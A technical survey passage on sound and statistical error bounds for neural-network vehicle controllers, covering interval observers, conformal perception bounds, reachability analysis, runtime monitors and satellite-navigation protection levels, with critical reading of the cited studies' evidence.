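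The bounds are sound but can be loose. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For example, two such neurons can form the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2. The first neuron's output lies in [0, 2] and the second's in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. But f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first neuron and x = 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared input.

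*Linear relaxation* keeps that fact by bounding each neuron between two straight lines in x. The first neuron is simply x on this range. The second lies below the line x/2 and above the line α·(x − 1), for any slope α from 0 to 1. Therefore:

- f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0;
- f(x) ≤ x − α·(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α.

A slope of 0 gives [0, 2] and a slope of 1 gives the exact answer, [0, 1]. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe software that searches for the best slopes by gradient descent. They add that its bounds, like those of other leading tools, are sound only up to rounding errors.

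*Exact optimisation* gives each ReLU neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and searches for the smallest and largest outputs. In the example, f equals x when the second neuron is off and 1 when it is on, so the search returns [0, 1]. However, the number of on–off combinations can double with every neuron whose state is uncertain.

*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) takes a third approach, which bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input. In the example, the slope of f is never negative, so f ranges from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. The slope bounds can become loose over a whole network, while working layer by layer loses the dependence on the input. Meyer therefore applies the method to every run of consecutive layers and intersects the results. The method also works for activation functions that sometimes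 decrease, which Xiang's method excludes.

An interval observer can also lose the dependence between the network's output and the vehicle's state. Suppose dx/dt = u and the controller sets u = −x, which brings any x back to zero. If the observer uses only the bounds x⁻ ≤ x ≤ x⁺, then it can only place u between −x⁺ and −x⁻. Its upper estimate therefore changes at the rate −x⁻ and its lower estimate at −x⁺, so the width grows at a rate equal to itself. The interval becomes about 2.7 times as wide every second, even though the true state shrinks by the same factor, and only corrections from a sensor can hold the width down. Xiang's width condition accounts for this growth with an extra term, found by multiplying the sizes of the weights through the layers. For a large network, that term could easily become too big for any gain to offset.

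The difficulty disappears if the network acts on exact sensor readings, because the observer can feed the same readings to its own copies of the network. Xiang shows that the gains then don't depend on the network, whatever its size, but this advantage requires exact readings.

### Cruise control and lane keeping, 2021–2024

Xiang's design allowed for uncertain inputs but not for sensor noise. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) allowed for bounded disturbances and noise, and needed one gain matrix instead of Xiang's two. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) then replaced interval arithmetic with exact optimisation and tested whether the intervals could reveal faults. *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and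 colleagues, 2024) again assumed exact sensor readings but chose the gains by a different method.

The evidence for these designs comes from simulations of small systems:

| | Simulated vehicle | Neural controller | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang | Two cars, 6 states, 100 seconds | Two layers of 20 neurons | Own speed, gap and relative speed, all exact |
| Lan and colleagues | Two cars, 6 states, steps of 0.1 seconds | Three hidden layers of 10 ReLU neurons | The same plus own position, each within 0.001 |
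| Wang and colleagues | One car's lane position and heading, 4 states, 10 seconds | Two hidden layers of 5 neurons | Four exact combinations of the 4 states |

All three designs require the engineer to know the vehicle's equations, every weight in the network, and limits on the starting state and the unknown inputs. In each simulation, the true states stayed between the bounds. The papers plot the intervals but don't give their widths as numbers, and none compares its observer with a Kalman filter.

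The fact that the states stayed between the bounds is weak evidence, since the theorems already guarantee this whenever their conditions hold. The set-ups also raise doubts about how much the observers had to infer. Wang and colleagues' four readings determine all four states exactly, so a monitor could calculate them with simple algebra and would have no hidden state to bound. Xiang's readings, by contrast, would not change if both cars were 100 metres further down the road, so no gain can shrink the uncertainty about the cars' absolute positions. The published width condition therefore cannot hold for this system, although the gap between the cars, which matters for safety, is measured directly. Lan and colleagues' extra position sensor removes this flaw.

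In both cruise-control simulations, no sensor measures the lead car's acceleration, which would show an overseer whether that car is braking. The condition that keeps errors non-negative prevents speed readings from narrowing the acceleration interval, just as it prevented position readings from narrowing the speed interval above. The lead car's acceleration command can be anything from −3 to 2 m/s², so the acceleration interval settles at a width of at least 5 m/s², however good the speed sensor is. This interval is guaranteed to contain the true acceleration, but it is far wider than the data require. With Lan and colleagues' sensors, subtracting two successive speed readings would give the average acceleration over the last tenth of a second to within 0.04 m/s².

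A change of coordinates can sometimes satisfy both conditions. Xiang mentions this option but did not use it for the cars. Its drawback is that converting the interval back to the original coordinates generally widens it.

Wang and colleagues addressed the extra term that a network adds to the width condition by using the fact that the line between any two points on the activation curve has a slope between 0 and 1. This gives a quadratic inequality for each neuron, which standard optimisation software can combine with the vehicle's equations to find suitable gains. The method changes how the engineer chooses the gains. While the vehicle is running, the monitor still bounds the network by interval arithmetic, so its bounds are still loose, as in the ReLU example.

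### Faults inside and outside the interval

Lan and colleagues use the usual verdicts for an envelope, except that they merge "unsafe" and "undecided" into "undefined". The observer can also make this check one step (0.1 seconds) ahead, which might be enough warning for an automatic brake but not for a driver.

For faults, the test is whether a signal leaves the interval that the observer computed for it. As with an empty set in the tank example, this proves that at least one assumption has failed. Lan and colleagues tried three faults:

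| Fault | Network's output against its interval | Measured gap against its predicted interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration command off by up to 0.3 m/s² | Detected with exact optimisation, missed with interval arithmetic | Not reported |
| Lead car's reported position off by up to 5 metres | Missed with both | Detected with both |
| Lead car's reported speed off by up to 1 m/s | Missed with both | Detected with both |

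The first row is the best evidence in this line of work that conservatism matters in practice. Both envelopes were sound, but the fault was small enough to stay inside the wider one. Computing the tighter bounds took an average of 0.006 seconds per step, well within the 0.1 seconds available, though a network with thousands of neurons might take far longer.

Still, this fault could be detected without an envelope. The observer already receives the readings that go to the controller, and the test assumes it also has access to the actual command. It could run a copy of the network on those readings and compare the copy's output with the actual command, which would reveal a command error of any size.

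The envelope is more useful against false data from the lead car, which could come from a faulty sensor or a cyberattack. A copy of the controller would receive the same false data and produce the same output. Checking the network's output against its interval didn't help either, because a large error in the input may change the output only slightly. The predicted gap exposed the error because it depended on the vehicle's equations and earlier readings. A Kalman filter's residual test uses the same information and might have caught these faults too, but Lan and colleagues did not try one. They also do not report how small a fault their test can detect.

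### Learning the unknown part of the model

Every design so far requires the vehicle's equations. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Vu, Bach and colleagues, October 2026) drops part of this requirement. The system obeys dx/dt = A·x + B·f(x, u) + E·d, where the function f is unknown, but the matrices A, B and E, the sensor equations and the limits on the disturbance d are still known. The observer is spread over several nodes, each with its own sensor, and neighbouring nodes exchange their upper and lower estimates. No node needs enough sensors to track the whole state, provided the network as a whole has enough.

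Each node replaces f with two learned models. Each model is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the estimates, and the node adjusts the weights while the system runs, using the mismatch between predicted and measured outputs. The upper model adds a safety margin and the lower one subtracts it. The margin must be at least as large as the error that would remain with the best possible weights, so the engineer needs to know an upper bound on that error.

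Vu and colleagues prove that the estimation errors and the weights stay bounded. They also prove that the interval contains the true state, under the further assumption that the current learned models bracket the true f at every moment. They say that bounded weights don't imply this assumption holds, and that even a temporary failure of it removes the guarantee.

Soundness therefore depends on the assumption that the models bracket f. With the best possible weights, the margin would ensure this, but nothing ensures it while the weights are still changing. A monitor can't check the assumption directly, because f is unknown. The assumption is also much harder to justify than a limit on a car's acceleration, which an engineer can derive from its brakes and engine. An engineer who knows a firm limit on f could run a second observer with that fixed limit, and use its wide interval for alarms and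 the learned one only as an estimate.

The learning method also has a gap. Each node reuses stored data to make the weights converge, but the published formula for these data includes the change in the true state between two times. The node has no access to that change, since it is estimating the true state.

The simulation has four states and five nodes, each with one sensor. Vu and colleagues report that learning made the intervals more than ten times narrower than those of an observer without it. But a narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the state, and the theory gives little assurance that it does here. Even the first result assumes that each node has at least as many sensor outputs as there are independent channels through which f enters, whereas in the simulation f enters through four channels and each node has one output. All weights start at zero, so the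 initial bracket is the margin on either side of zero. The first component of f is about 0.18 at the simulation's starting state, so the margin must be at least that large, but the paper doesn't give its value. The length of the simulation is also unclear, because the set-up specifies 25 seconds and the results describe weights that settle after 100 to 200.

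## Controllers that steer by camera: reachable sets with conformal error bounds

The observers described so far rely on an equation that links the state to the sensor reading. A camera has no usable equation of this kind, because the same position can produce very different images when the light, contrast or blur changes. A sound bound would require a model of every image a given state can produce.

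*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) explains why such models are hard to get. Physical models of cameras and lidar (laser range sensors) are simple enough to analyse, but they leave out effects such as reflected laser beams. A generative network can imitate those effects, but verification tools can't easily analyse its output pixel by pixel through a control loop, and its images may not match real ones.

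The usual solution is to treat the camera and the neural network that interprets its images as one imperfect sensor. Its output is y = g(x) + v, where g(x) is the quantity the controller needs, such as the car's position, and v is the perception error. The vehicle's equations and the controller are known, so only v needs a bound. In one of Geng and colleagues' tests, the network can only output positions on a track 1.8 units long, so its error can never exceed 1.8. That bound is sound but too wide to be useful. A narrower one has to come from data, which makes its guarantee statistical.

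### Split conformal prediction

The usual way to get such a bound is *split conformal prediction*. "Split" means that the calibration data are separate from the data that trained the network. The method has three steps:

1. Train the perception network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on n new cases for which the true state is known, and record a *score* for each. Here the score is the size of the error, |y − g(x)|.
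3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the bound q, where k = ceil((n+1)(1−α)). The function ceil rounds up, and α is the acceptable probability of a miss.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.05, k = ceil(100 × 0.95) = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

The proof only involves counting. The new case's score and the 99 calibration scores make a set of 100. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if at least 95 calibration scores are below it, so its rank must be 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, the new score stays within the bound with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase this probability.

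The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the network to be accurate. If the network is bad, the bound is wide but still valid. A finite 95 per cent bound requires at least 19 cases. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than n, so the only valid bound is infinite.

### Fifty steps

A controller uses the camera many times during a run, and one large error could cause a crash. The simplest way to cover a whole run is a *union bound*. The probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the miss probabilities at each step, so to get 95 per cent coverage over 50 steps, a developer can allow each step a miss probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001. Each step then needs 99.9 per cent coverage, which requires at least 999 calibration cases. With exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest calibration error at that step. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99.9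 per cent bound is about 1.7 times as wide as a 95 per cent one.

A method that needs fewer runs is to score each run by its largest error at any step, then apply the rank formula to those scores. Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, and 19 runs are enough for any number of steps. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) do this for a simulated vehicle that avoids obstacles using noisy position readings. They calibrated on 500 five-second runs and got a radius of 0.0742 for the error in the estimated state. Their controller treats each obstacle, whose true radius is 2, as slightly larger to allow for this error.

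Another of their constants seems too small. To cover the time between samples, they assume that the estimation error changes at a rate of at most 0.0146, but the simulated disturbance alone can change the velocity error at a rate of 0.1. The samples are only 0.02 seconds apart, so the practical effect is probably small, but the formal guarantee doesn't hold with that constant.

When each run is scored only by its largest error, the worst moment sets the bound for every moment. One solution is to divide each error by its typical size at that step before taking the maximum. A 2024 method by Cleaveland and colleagues goes further and optimises a weight for each step, which gives a *time-based* bound that is wider at steps where errors tend to be large and narrower where they tend to be small.

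### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 95 per cent coverage in the proof is an average over both calibration sets and new cases, which statisticians call *marginal* coverage. A developer calibrates once and uses the same bound for every run, so the coverage of that particular bound matters more.

That coverage varies with the calibration cases drawn. For a bound computed from 99 cases, it averages 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that coverage falls below 95 per cent for 43.6 per cent of calibration sets of 100 cases. The marginal guarantee still holds because it concerns average coverage over all calibration sets.

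A *calibration-conditional* guarantee adds a second probability, for example 95 per cent confidence that the bound covers at least 95 per cent of new cases. Suppose the bound is the largest of n independent scores. It covers too little only if all n scores fall in the lower 95 per cent of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent at n = 59, so the guarantee needs at least 59 runs. With 99 runs, the developer has to use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. The runs must also be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

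In the *holdout method*, a developer fixes a bound first and then estimates its miss rate from new runs. If there are no misses in 59 runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent. Conformal prediction instead starts with a chosen miss rate and adjusts the bound. A third approach, *scenario optimisation*, looks for the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all the sampled outcomes except a few that it discards.

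Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the three methods on a chaotic oscillator, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 15,000 test samples, the holdout method bounded the miss rate at 0.73 per cent on average and conformal prediction at 0.84 per cent. Conformal prediction did worse because it must fix its error rate before seeing the data. To use the observed number of misses, the guarantee must hold for every possible number at once. Conformal prediction also needed 1,047 samples to keep its coverage within five percentage points of 95 per cent, and 72,347 to keep it within half a point.

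Dietrich and colleagues therefore recommend the holdout method for a set that is already good, and consider conformal prediction useful mainly for correcting a poor one. A developer with a new perception network has no bound to test yet, which favors conformal prediction. But the developer could also guess a bound from half the runs and test it on the other half.

### How the error bound enters a reachable set

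*Reachability analysis* computes a system's reachable sets one step at a time. With a perception error of at most q, each step works as follows:

1. Find every value of g(x) for the current set of states, and widen the result by q on both sides. This gives every output the perception network could produce.
2. Bound the commands that the controller could give in response.
3. Put all these states and commands through the vehicle's equations to get the next set.

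This resembles the prediction step of a set observer. It has no correction step because the analysis is normally done before the vehicle moves, when there are no readings to use.

Suppose a car's position obeys x′ = x + u and the controller sets u = −0.5·y, where y = x + v and the perception error v is at most q in size. Then x′ = 0.5·x − 0.5·v. If the reachable set extends a distance w either side of zero, the next one extends 0.5·w + 0.5·q, and this distance converges to q. The bound on the perception error therefore determines how precisely the car can be located in the long run. If the analysis bounds x and u separately, it loses the dependence between them, as can happen with an interval observer, and the set grows without limit.

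Verisig, the tool that Geng and colleagues use, tracks this dependence with *Taylor models*. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

If every error in a run stays within its bound, the run stays within the reachable sets at every step. At least 95 per cent of runs meet that condition, so at least 95 per cent stay within the sets. If the sets never touch an obstacle, the probability of a collision is at most 5 per cent.

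This guarantee is weaker than that of a sound set in two ways. The 5 per cent is an average over starting states drawn the same way as in the calibration runs, so some starting states may be much more dangerous than others. And once an error exceeds its bound, the guarantee sets no limit on how far the car could stray.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on a vehicle's state than on how long it has been moving; images may blur at high speed, for example. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) use this to get narrower bounds in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They divide the states into regions and give each its own error bound. The score for a region is the largest error during the part of a run that lies in it. Each of the M regions has a miss probability of α/M, so by a union bound,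 all the error bounds hold for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. With seven regions, the union bound has seven terms, instead of 90 terms for 90 time steps.

More regions allow a closer fit but require higher coverage in each. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries. It favors narrow error bounds in regions the car visits often, and gives more weight to early steps because errors made there have longer to grow. The algorithm has to choose the boundaries using different runs from those that set the bounds. Otherwise the calibration errors would be smaller than new ones and would not be exchangeable with them.

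Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to roll up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. A perception network estimated the car's position from a greyscale image. A second network, the controller, received this estimate and the car's true velocity. They simulated 4,000 runs with blurred images, which the perception network had not seen in training. They used 500 runs to choose regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

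With one constant error bound, the largest reachable set was 0.939 units wide, more than half the track. The time-based bounds reduced this width to 0.225, and using seven well-chosen regions reduced it to 0.115. With two regions it was still 0.456, and with seven regions of equal size it was 0.203. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing the boundaries well.

In December 2025, Geng and colleagues repeated this test with a better-tuned baseline and added a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table compares the methods, each at the settings that gave its smallest total set size.

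| | State-based | Time-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Mountain Car**, total width over 90 steps | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Largest set | 0.115 | 0.177 |
| Test runs with all errors within bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| **Racing car**, total area over 50 steps | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs with all errors within bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
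| Computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

On Mountain Car, the state-based method improves on the time-based one, but by less than in February. Its advantage in the largest set fell from about half to about a third, because the time-based method did better with 200 tuning runs than with 100. The time-based method did worse with 150 runs than with either 100 or 200, so luck in the choice of runs probably affects the comparison. On the racing car, the two methods are almost equal in area, and the state-based method guarantees about one centimetre more clearance from the walls. The coverage of 94.2 per cent is consistent with the theory, because a marginal coverage guarantee allows an individual calibration set to fall slightly short.

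The computing time comes from branching. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the analysis has to follow each part separately with its own error bound. This made the state-based method about five times slower on Mountain Car. The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the analysis also splits whenever both commands are possible. Geng and colleagues limit this by merging similar branches into one larger set. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 centimetres from the walls. With 100 branches it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 centimetres, and allowing 500 branches tripled the time without increasing the distance. The analysis runs once, before deployment, but these running times would make it hard to repeat after every change to the controller.

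The improvements are in the size of the sets. For Mountain Car, Geng and colleagues report the total width but not the share of starting positions from which the car provably reaches the top. That share would be more useful to an overseer.

### Reachable sets from samples alone

Instead of analyzing the vehicle's equations, a developer could simulate many runs and draw a set around the places where they end. The 59-run minimum applies here too, whatever the number of states or steps, so this method seems to need much less computation than reachability analysis. The guarantee only limits the share of runs that end outside the set. Those runs could end far from it, perhaps inside an obstacle.

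Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask how many samples it takes to get the *shape* right, so that no reachable state is further than r from the estimated set and no part of the estimate is further than r from a reachable state. Let n be the number of states, R the size of the starting set, T the time horizon, and L a limit on how fast neighbouring runs can separate. They prove that for some systems, any method that uses independent samples will fail with probability above δ if it has fewer than

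(e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

samples. With LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 200 samples for two states, 39,000 for four and 1.3 billion for eight. Doubling the time horizon with eight states multiplies the number by roughly another 3,000.

This is a worst case, and a particular system may be easier. Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two to four joints. According to the slopes they report, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with four states and about 65 times as many for one with eight. Choosing starting states adaptively to find the edges of the set reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, but the factors still rise with the number of states.

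These results are the best argument for combining statistics with known equations. Waite and colleagues sample only the perception error, but their analysis covers every starting state and every combination of errors within the bounds, including combinations that never occurred in the calibration runs. This coverage depends on the equations being right.

### Monitoring from images while the vehicle runs

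A monitor can also apply a conformal bound directly to a safety measure while the vehicle is moving. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress images into a latent of 128 numbers and to predict safety margins, such as the clearance in front, from that latent. The monitor subtracts a conformal radius from each prediction and reports "safe" if the result is still positive, or "uncertain" otherwise.

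Many safety rules apply to a period of time, for example that the front clearance must have stayed positive over the last 17 steps. The first of Hoxha and colleagues' two monitors predicts the margin at each step and takes the minimum over the period. The second predicts the minimum directly. Taking a minimum or maximum never amplifies errors, so one calibration can cover every rule built from the same basic conditions, and an operator can change the rule without retraining the network. They tested this on a simulated robot at a pedestrian crossing, with 90 per cent coverage and 1,000 calibration runs. For the 17-step rule, almost every moment was safe, so the last column should be close to 100 per cent.

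| What the guarantee covers | Method | Radius | Moments reported safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random moment per run | Union bound over steps | 6.68 | 36% |
| One random moment per run | Predict each step | 2.25 | 60% |
| One random moment per run | Predict the minimum | 0.56 | 87% |
| Every moment of a run | Predict each step | 6.67 | 36% |
| Every moment of a run | Predict the minimum | 5.61 | 37% |

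The second monitor is clearly better when the guarantee covers a single moment, but its advantage almost disappears when the guarantee has to cover the whole run. With a whole-run guarantee, an overseer who treated "uncertain" as an alarm would get false alarms more than 60 per cent of the time.

A more serious problem with the single-moment guarantee is that, when danger is rare, a monitor can meet the guarantee and still miss much of the danger. This happened in Hoxha and colleagues' second test, which used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, drawn as simple overhead images. One of the rules held at 96 per cent of moments. The second monitor met its coverage target, but it reported "safe" at 32 per cent of the moments when the rule was broken. Those errors made up only about 1.3 per cent of all moments, and the guarantee allows misses at 10 per cent. The whole-run guarantee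 removed these false reports of safety in the test, but the monitor then reported "safe" only 52 per cent of the time.

Calibrating on unsafe cases alone addresses this directly. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that uses flight data instead of images to tell test pilots when to abandon a manoeuvre on an aircraft whose exact behaviour is uncertain. They simulated aircraft with random parameters until 50 runs had exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration, and recorded the data from a quarter of a second before each failure. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and checks whether the prediction is closer to the safe or unsafe examples. The rank formula sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of *unsafe* runs.

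With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the formula can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. In tests on 500 simulated runs, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. The method gives no guarantee about false alarms, and a simpler monitor that applied a threshold to the predicted acceleration raised fewer of them. The learned comparison is therefore mainly useful when nobody can write down the safety limit. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so a warning that short leaves a pilot almost no time to correct the aircraft.

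I think this is the right kind of guarantee for an overseer worried about missed alarms. However, it requires someone to produce realistic unsafe runs, which is possible in a simulator but much harder for failures nobody has foreseen.

### Distribution shift and robust bounds

All of these guarantees require new runs to resemble the calibration runs. The blur in the Mountain Car tests was new to the perception network but present in the calibration runs, so the bounds already allowed for it and the blur doesn't test this requirement. The guarantees would not cover fog that appeared only after calibration.

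The controller can also cause a shift, because it determines where the vehicle goes and so which images the camera captures. Waite and colleagues therefore collected their data with the controller they meant to verify, and left other controllers to future work. In Jahanshahi and Chen's design, the error bound affects the controller and the controller affects the errors, so they repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing. In their example, the repetition makes no difference because the commands cancel out of the estimation error.

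Huang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the controller. They fit a model to recorded runs, use it to predict the state from the commands actually given, and calibrate on the gap between the prediction and the true state. If the system is linear and the fitted model is exact, this gap contains only noise, which a new controller doesn't affect. In their experiments, average coverage stayed above 99 per cent after the starting states and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. This doesn't solve the problem for a camera, whose errors can depend on where the controller takes the vehicle.

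*Robust* conformal prediction allows for a shift but assumes a limit on its size. Hoxha and colleagues suggest it for differences in weather or region. In the simplest version, the developer assumes that the probability of any event differs by at most ε between calibration and use. Coverage can then fall by at most ε, so calibrating at 1 − α + ε restores the original guarantee. The table shows how much wider the error bounds must be to keep 95 per cent coverage, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

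| Largest shift allowed (ε) | Calibrate at | Minimum calibration cases | Width of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 33 | 1.11 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 | 1.31 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 999 | 1.68 |
| 0.05 | 100% | No number is enough | Unlimited |

Allowing for a small shift widens the bounds only slightly, but the added width rises steeply as ε approaches α. It rises faster still if large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. The reachability analysis adds this extra width at every step, so the final sets can grow by more than the table suggests.

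When the bound covers a whole run, ε has to limit the shift in the distribution of entire runs. A change of 0.001 at each step can add up to 0.05 over 50 steps, which is enough to make the bound infinite. The calibration data can't show how large ε should be, because they contain no cases from the new conditions. A developer could collect runs in fog and compare their scores with the originals, but that only helps with the kinds of weather tested. Adaptive conformal inference avoids choosing ε by adjusting the threshold as new errors come in. But measuring those errors requires the car's true position, and a car that steers by camera usually has no second way to measure it.

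## Satellite navigation: protection levels in service

Unlike a car that steers by camera, a satellite receiver usually gets more measurements than it needs. It has to work out three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so four satellites are enough, and it can use any extra signals to check the measurements against each other. Aviation engineers used this redundancy to build a system in which a bound on the position error determines whether anyone may use the position at all. In *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trace this system back several decades and describe how it is now spreading to cars and mobile networks.

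### Alert limits and availability

The main terms apply to a particular operation, such as landing an aircraft. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, define four of them:

- The *alert limit* is the largest position error the operation can tolerate.
- The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and an effective warning.
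- *Hazardous misleading information* is the event to avoid: the error is beyond the alert limit, the system still offers the position for use, and no effective warning arrives in time.
- *Integrity risk* is the probability of that event during the operation.

The receiver can't observe its own error, so it computes a bound on it, called the *protection level*. The error should have only a very small, specified probability of exceeding this bound without warning, even if one of the measurements is faulty. If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, the system declares the service unavailable. An aircraft may be within a metre of its reported position and still lose the service, because the available measurements can't rule out a much larger error. "Unavailable" therefore means "undecided", and operators have agreed in advance to treat it as an alarm and fall back on other instruments.

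Under this rule, poor data also raise the protection level and trigger the alarm. This avoids the failure seen with satellite collisions, where poor tracking data lowered the computed risk and prevented an alarm.

One demanding case is LPV-200, an approach in which satellite signals guide an aircraft down to 200 feet. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives its vertical alert limit as 35 metres. The paper takes its risk budgets from a joint EU–US working group, which allows 98 in a billion for vertical errors and 2 in a billion for horizontal ones, or one in ten million altogether. Requirements for cars can be stricter. Saleh and colleagues cite a sideways alert limit of 0.72 metres for a mid-size car on a freeway, with at most one failure per 100 million hours.

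### Computing a protection level

The calculation needs three inputs. The first is an *overbound* for each satellite's normal ranging error, a distribution that gives large errors at least their true probability. Designers usually choose a bell curve and allow for a constant bias in either direction. The second is a list of fault modes, such as "satellite 3 is faulty", each with a prior probability. The third is the risk budget.

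Suppose satellite 3 is faulty. The receiver computes its position twice, once with all satellites and once without satellite 3. If the two positions differ by more than a threshold T, the receiver raises an alarm. Otherwise, the error of the all-satellite position is at most T plus the error of the position computed without satellite 3, which the fault doesn't affect. An undetected fault can therefore push the all-satellite error past the protection level PL only if the error without satellite 3 exceeds PL − T.

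Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, write the total risk along one axis as

2·Q((PL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₘ·Q((PL − Tₘ − bₘ)/σₘ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds z. The first term covers the fault-free case, with standard deviation σ₀ and bias allowance b₀. The sum covers the fault modes, each with prior probability pₘ and its own threshold, bias allowance and standard deviation. The protection level is the smallest PL that keeps the total within the budget.

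For example, a receiver uses eight satellites to find its height. Its standard deviation is 2 metres with all eight and 3 metres with any one left out, and the bias allowances are 1 and 1.5 metres. Each satellite has a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty, and the vertical budget is 5 in 100 million. (The example ignores faults that affect several satellites at once.)

1. *Threshold.* The difference between the two solutions has a standard deviation of √(3² − 2²) ≈ 2.24 metres. To keep false alerts to two in a million over all eight tests, T has to be 5.16 times this, or 11.5 metres.
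2. *Fault modes.* Together they have a probability of 8 in 100,000, so Q may be at most 0.000625. This corresponds to 3.23 standard deviations, or 9.7 metres.
3. *Total.* The protection level is 11.5 + 1.5 + 9.7 = 22.7 metres. At that distance, the fault-free term is negligible.

The service is available because the protection level, 22.7 metres, is below the limit of 35 metres. Allowing for possible faults nearly doubles the protection level, which would otherwise have been 11.9 metres.

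Suppose the satellites bunch together in the sky, and the two standard deviations rise to 3 and 5 metres. With the same bias allowances, the protection level becomes about 38 metres and the service is unavailable, although the height estimate is probably still within 7 metres of the truth.

The guarantee behind a protection level is a probability computed from a model whose inputs engineers have deliberately made pessimistic and can audit against years of satellite data. A protection level is not a sound envelope, because a bell curve has no largest value and no finite bound could contain every error it allows. If faults were really ten times as common as assumed, the risk in this example would be about ten times the budget, and nothing in the receiver would show it.

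### The Stanford diagram

Engineers test protection levels by recording the true error with a better instrument and plotting it against the protection level at each moment. On this *Stanford diagram*, the true error runs along the horizontal axis and the protection level up the vertical one. A diagonal marks where the two are equal, and the alert limit appears on both axes. These lines separate five outcomes:

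| Region | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Error < protection level < alert limit | The bound holds and the position is in use |
| Misleading information | Protection level < error < alert limit | The bound fails, but the error is tolerable |
| Hazardous misleading information | Protection level < alert limit < error | The position is in use and dangerously wrong |
| System unavailable | Protection level above both the error and the alert limit | The bound holds, but the position is not in use |
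| Unavailable and misleading | Alert limit < protection level < error | The bound fails, but the position is not in use |

The "system unavailable" region includes both correct and false alarms. An alarm is correct if the true error is beyond the alert limit, and false otherwise. A single availability figure doesn't distinguish between them, but the test data usually show which is which.

### Two drives in Hong Kong

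Hu and colleagues combined satellite signals with motion-sensor data to compute protection levels on two drives. They set alert limits of 15 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically.

| | Main road, 21.8 km | Dense urban streets, 4.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds with a valid protection level | 1,310 of 1,311 | 1,241 of 1,493 |
| Valid bounds that contained the error | All | All |
| Typical horizontal error (root mean square) | 7.9 m | 5.0 m |
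| Horizontal availability | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Vertical availability | 98.7% | 73.3% |

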